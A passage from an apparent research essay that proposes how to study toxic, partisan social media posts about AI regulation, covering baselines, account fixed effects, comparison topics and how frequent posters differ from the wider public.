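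They would also need to record whom each toxic post attacked and which party its author supported. Targets are harder to identify than toxicity. In the Reddit study, the language model's label for the target differed from the human label in 30 of the 88 posts that both had labelled toxic, although the model confused supporters of AI with opponents in only five. The researchers could infer an author's party from the politicians the account had shared before AI became a major political issue.

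### A baseline and a fair comparison

The original study had a clear baseline, the last quarter of 2019, because nobody then expected a pandemic. For AI, a suitable event is Trump's series of hoax posts on 14 September 2026. His speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in November could serve as a second event for posts about treaties.

The baseline should end well before the event. *Measuring Social Media Polarization Using Large Language Models and Heuristic Rules* (Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu, 2026) found that polarization can rise before a well-publicised event as people anticipate it, but jumps after a sudden one. Trump's posts were sudden, but the attack on Hugging Face and Dario Amodei's essay came shortly before them. A baseline from the second quarter of 2026 would avoid all three. The researchers would also have to exclude posts that only quoted Trump, because his mention of global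 warming would make them seem to link AI to climate.

If more people use AI to draft their posts, the posts may become politer while the people posting them remain just as angry, which could distort the comparison over time. The title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) sums up this problem. Comparing posts from the same day would reduce the distortion.

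Account fixed effects would again compare each person's posts only with that person's other posts. Narimanzadeh and colleagues could not use them for Reddit because their data did not identify users, but newer Reddit archives do. The comparison needs people who post repeatedly, but 73 per cent of the users in Zhang and colleagues' data posted only once.

The most important addition is a comparison topic, such as guns or immigration, because the results of Hanley and Durumeric suggest that mentioning any second political subject might make an AI post more toxic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of posts about AI rules are toxic, rising to 18 per cent when the same people also mention guns. If the figure for posts that mention vaccines is 19 per cent, vaccines add almost nothing beyond ordinary political toxicity, but if it is 28 per cent, something about the pandemic also adds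 to the toxicity.

| Result of the new study | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Mentions of vaccines, climate or global bodies add more toxicity than mentions of guns or immigration, and opponents of AI rules, mostly Republicans, attack regulators and experts | Inherited hostility |
| Those mentions add little, and people from both parties direct their anger at AI companies | Lasting cross-party support |
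| Mentions of global bodies add much more toxicity to posts about treaties than to posts about domestic tests | Reaction depends on the measure |
| Vaccines, climate, guns and immigration all add about the same amount | General political toxicity, with no special role for COVID-19 or climate |
| Democrats attack AI companies and Republicans attack the companies' critics, whether or not they mention older issues | A new partisan dispute with its own causes |

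Before fitting any model, the researchers should count how many posts about AI rules mention vaccines, climate or global bodies. If only a few do, those posts could not account for much of the hostility.

Surveys would also need to back the result that fits lasting cross-party support, because people can share anger at companies without wanting safety rules. For the third forecast, the posts about treaties and the posts about domestic rules should discuss measures of similar strictness.

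### People who post and people who don't

Even a well-designed study of posts about AI rules would describe an unusual group of people. According to a newspaper analysis excerpted by The Living Library, people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe conspiracy theories, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. People with strong views on vaccines are also the most likely to bring vaccines into an argument about AI, so the study would probably find a higher proportion of them than there is among voters.

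Most people who post are not hostile either. According to figures from Zhang and colleagues, nearly nine in ten of the 175,246 people who posted in the 25 communities studied wrote nothing toxic in three and a half years. Of those who posted once, 8 per cent wrote something toxic, compared with 73 per cent of the 70 people who posted more than 100 times. Frequent posters are not necessarily ruder in any one post, since they have far more chances to write something toxic, but readers see much more of them.

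Platforms can make this worse. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research in which X's algorithm learned from users' angry replies and showed them more posts like the ones that had provoked them. This happened across the political spectrum, but more to Democrats. A Democrat who argues with one post attacking AI regulation may therefore see many more and conclude, contrary to the surveys, that most Republicans oppose it.

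Hostile posts are a poor measure of public opinion, but they can influence it. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite research that links incivility with less willingness to engage with other people and lower trust in institutions and scientists. Moderates who might have defended a rule on AI testing may stay silent to avoid abuse.

Researchers could measure how far posters differ from everyone else by surveying a random sample of adults and asking for their account names. Each person would rate supporters and opponents of AI rules on the feeling thermometer. If frequent posters gave the other side an average of 15 degrees and people who never post gave it 45, the online debate would greatly exaggerate how much Americans dislike each other over AI. If both groups gave about 15, the hostility on social media would be a fair guide to feelings that most people keep to themselves.
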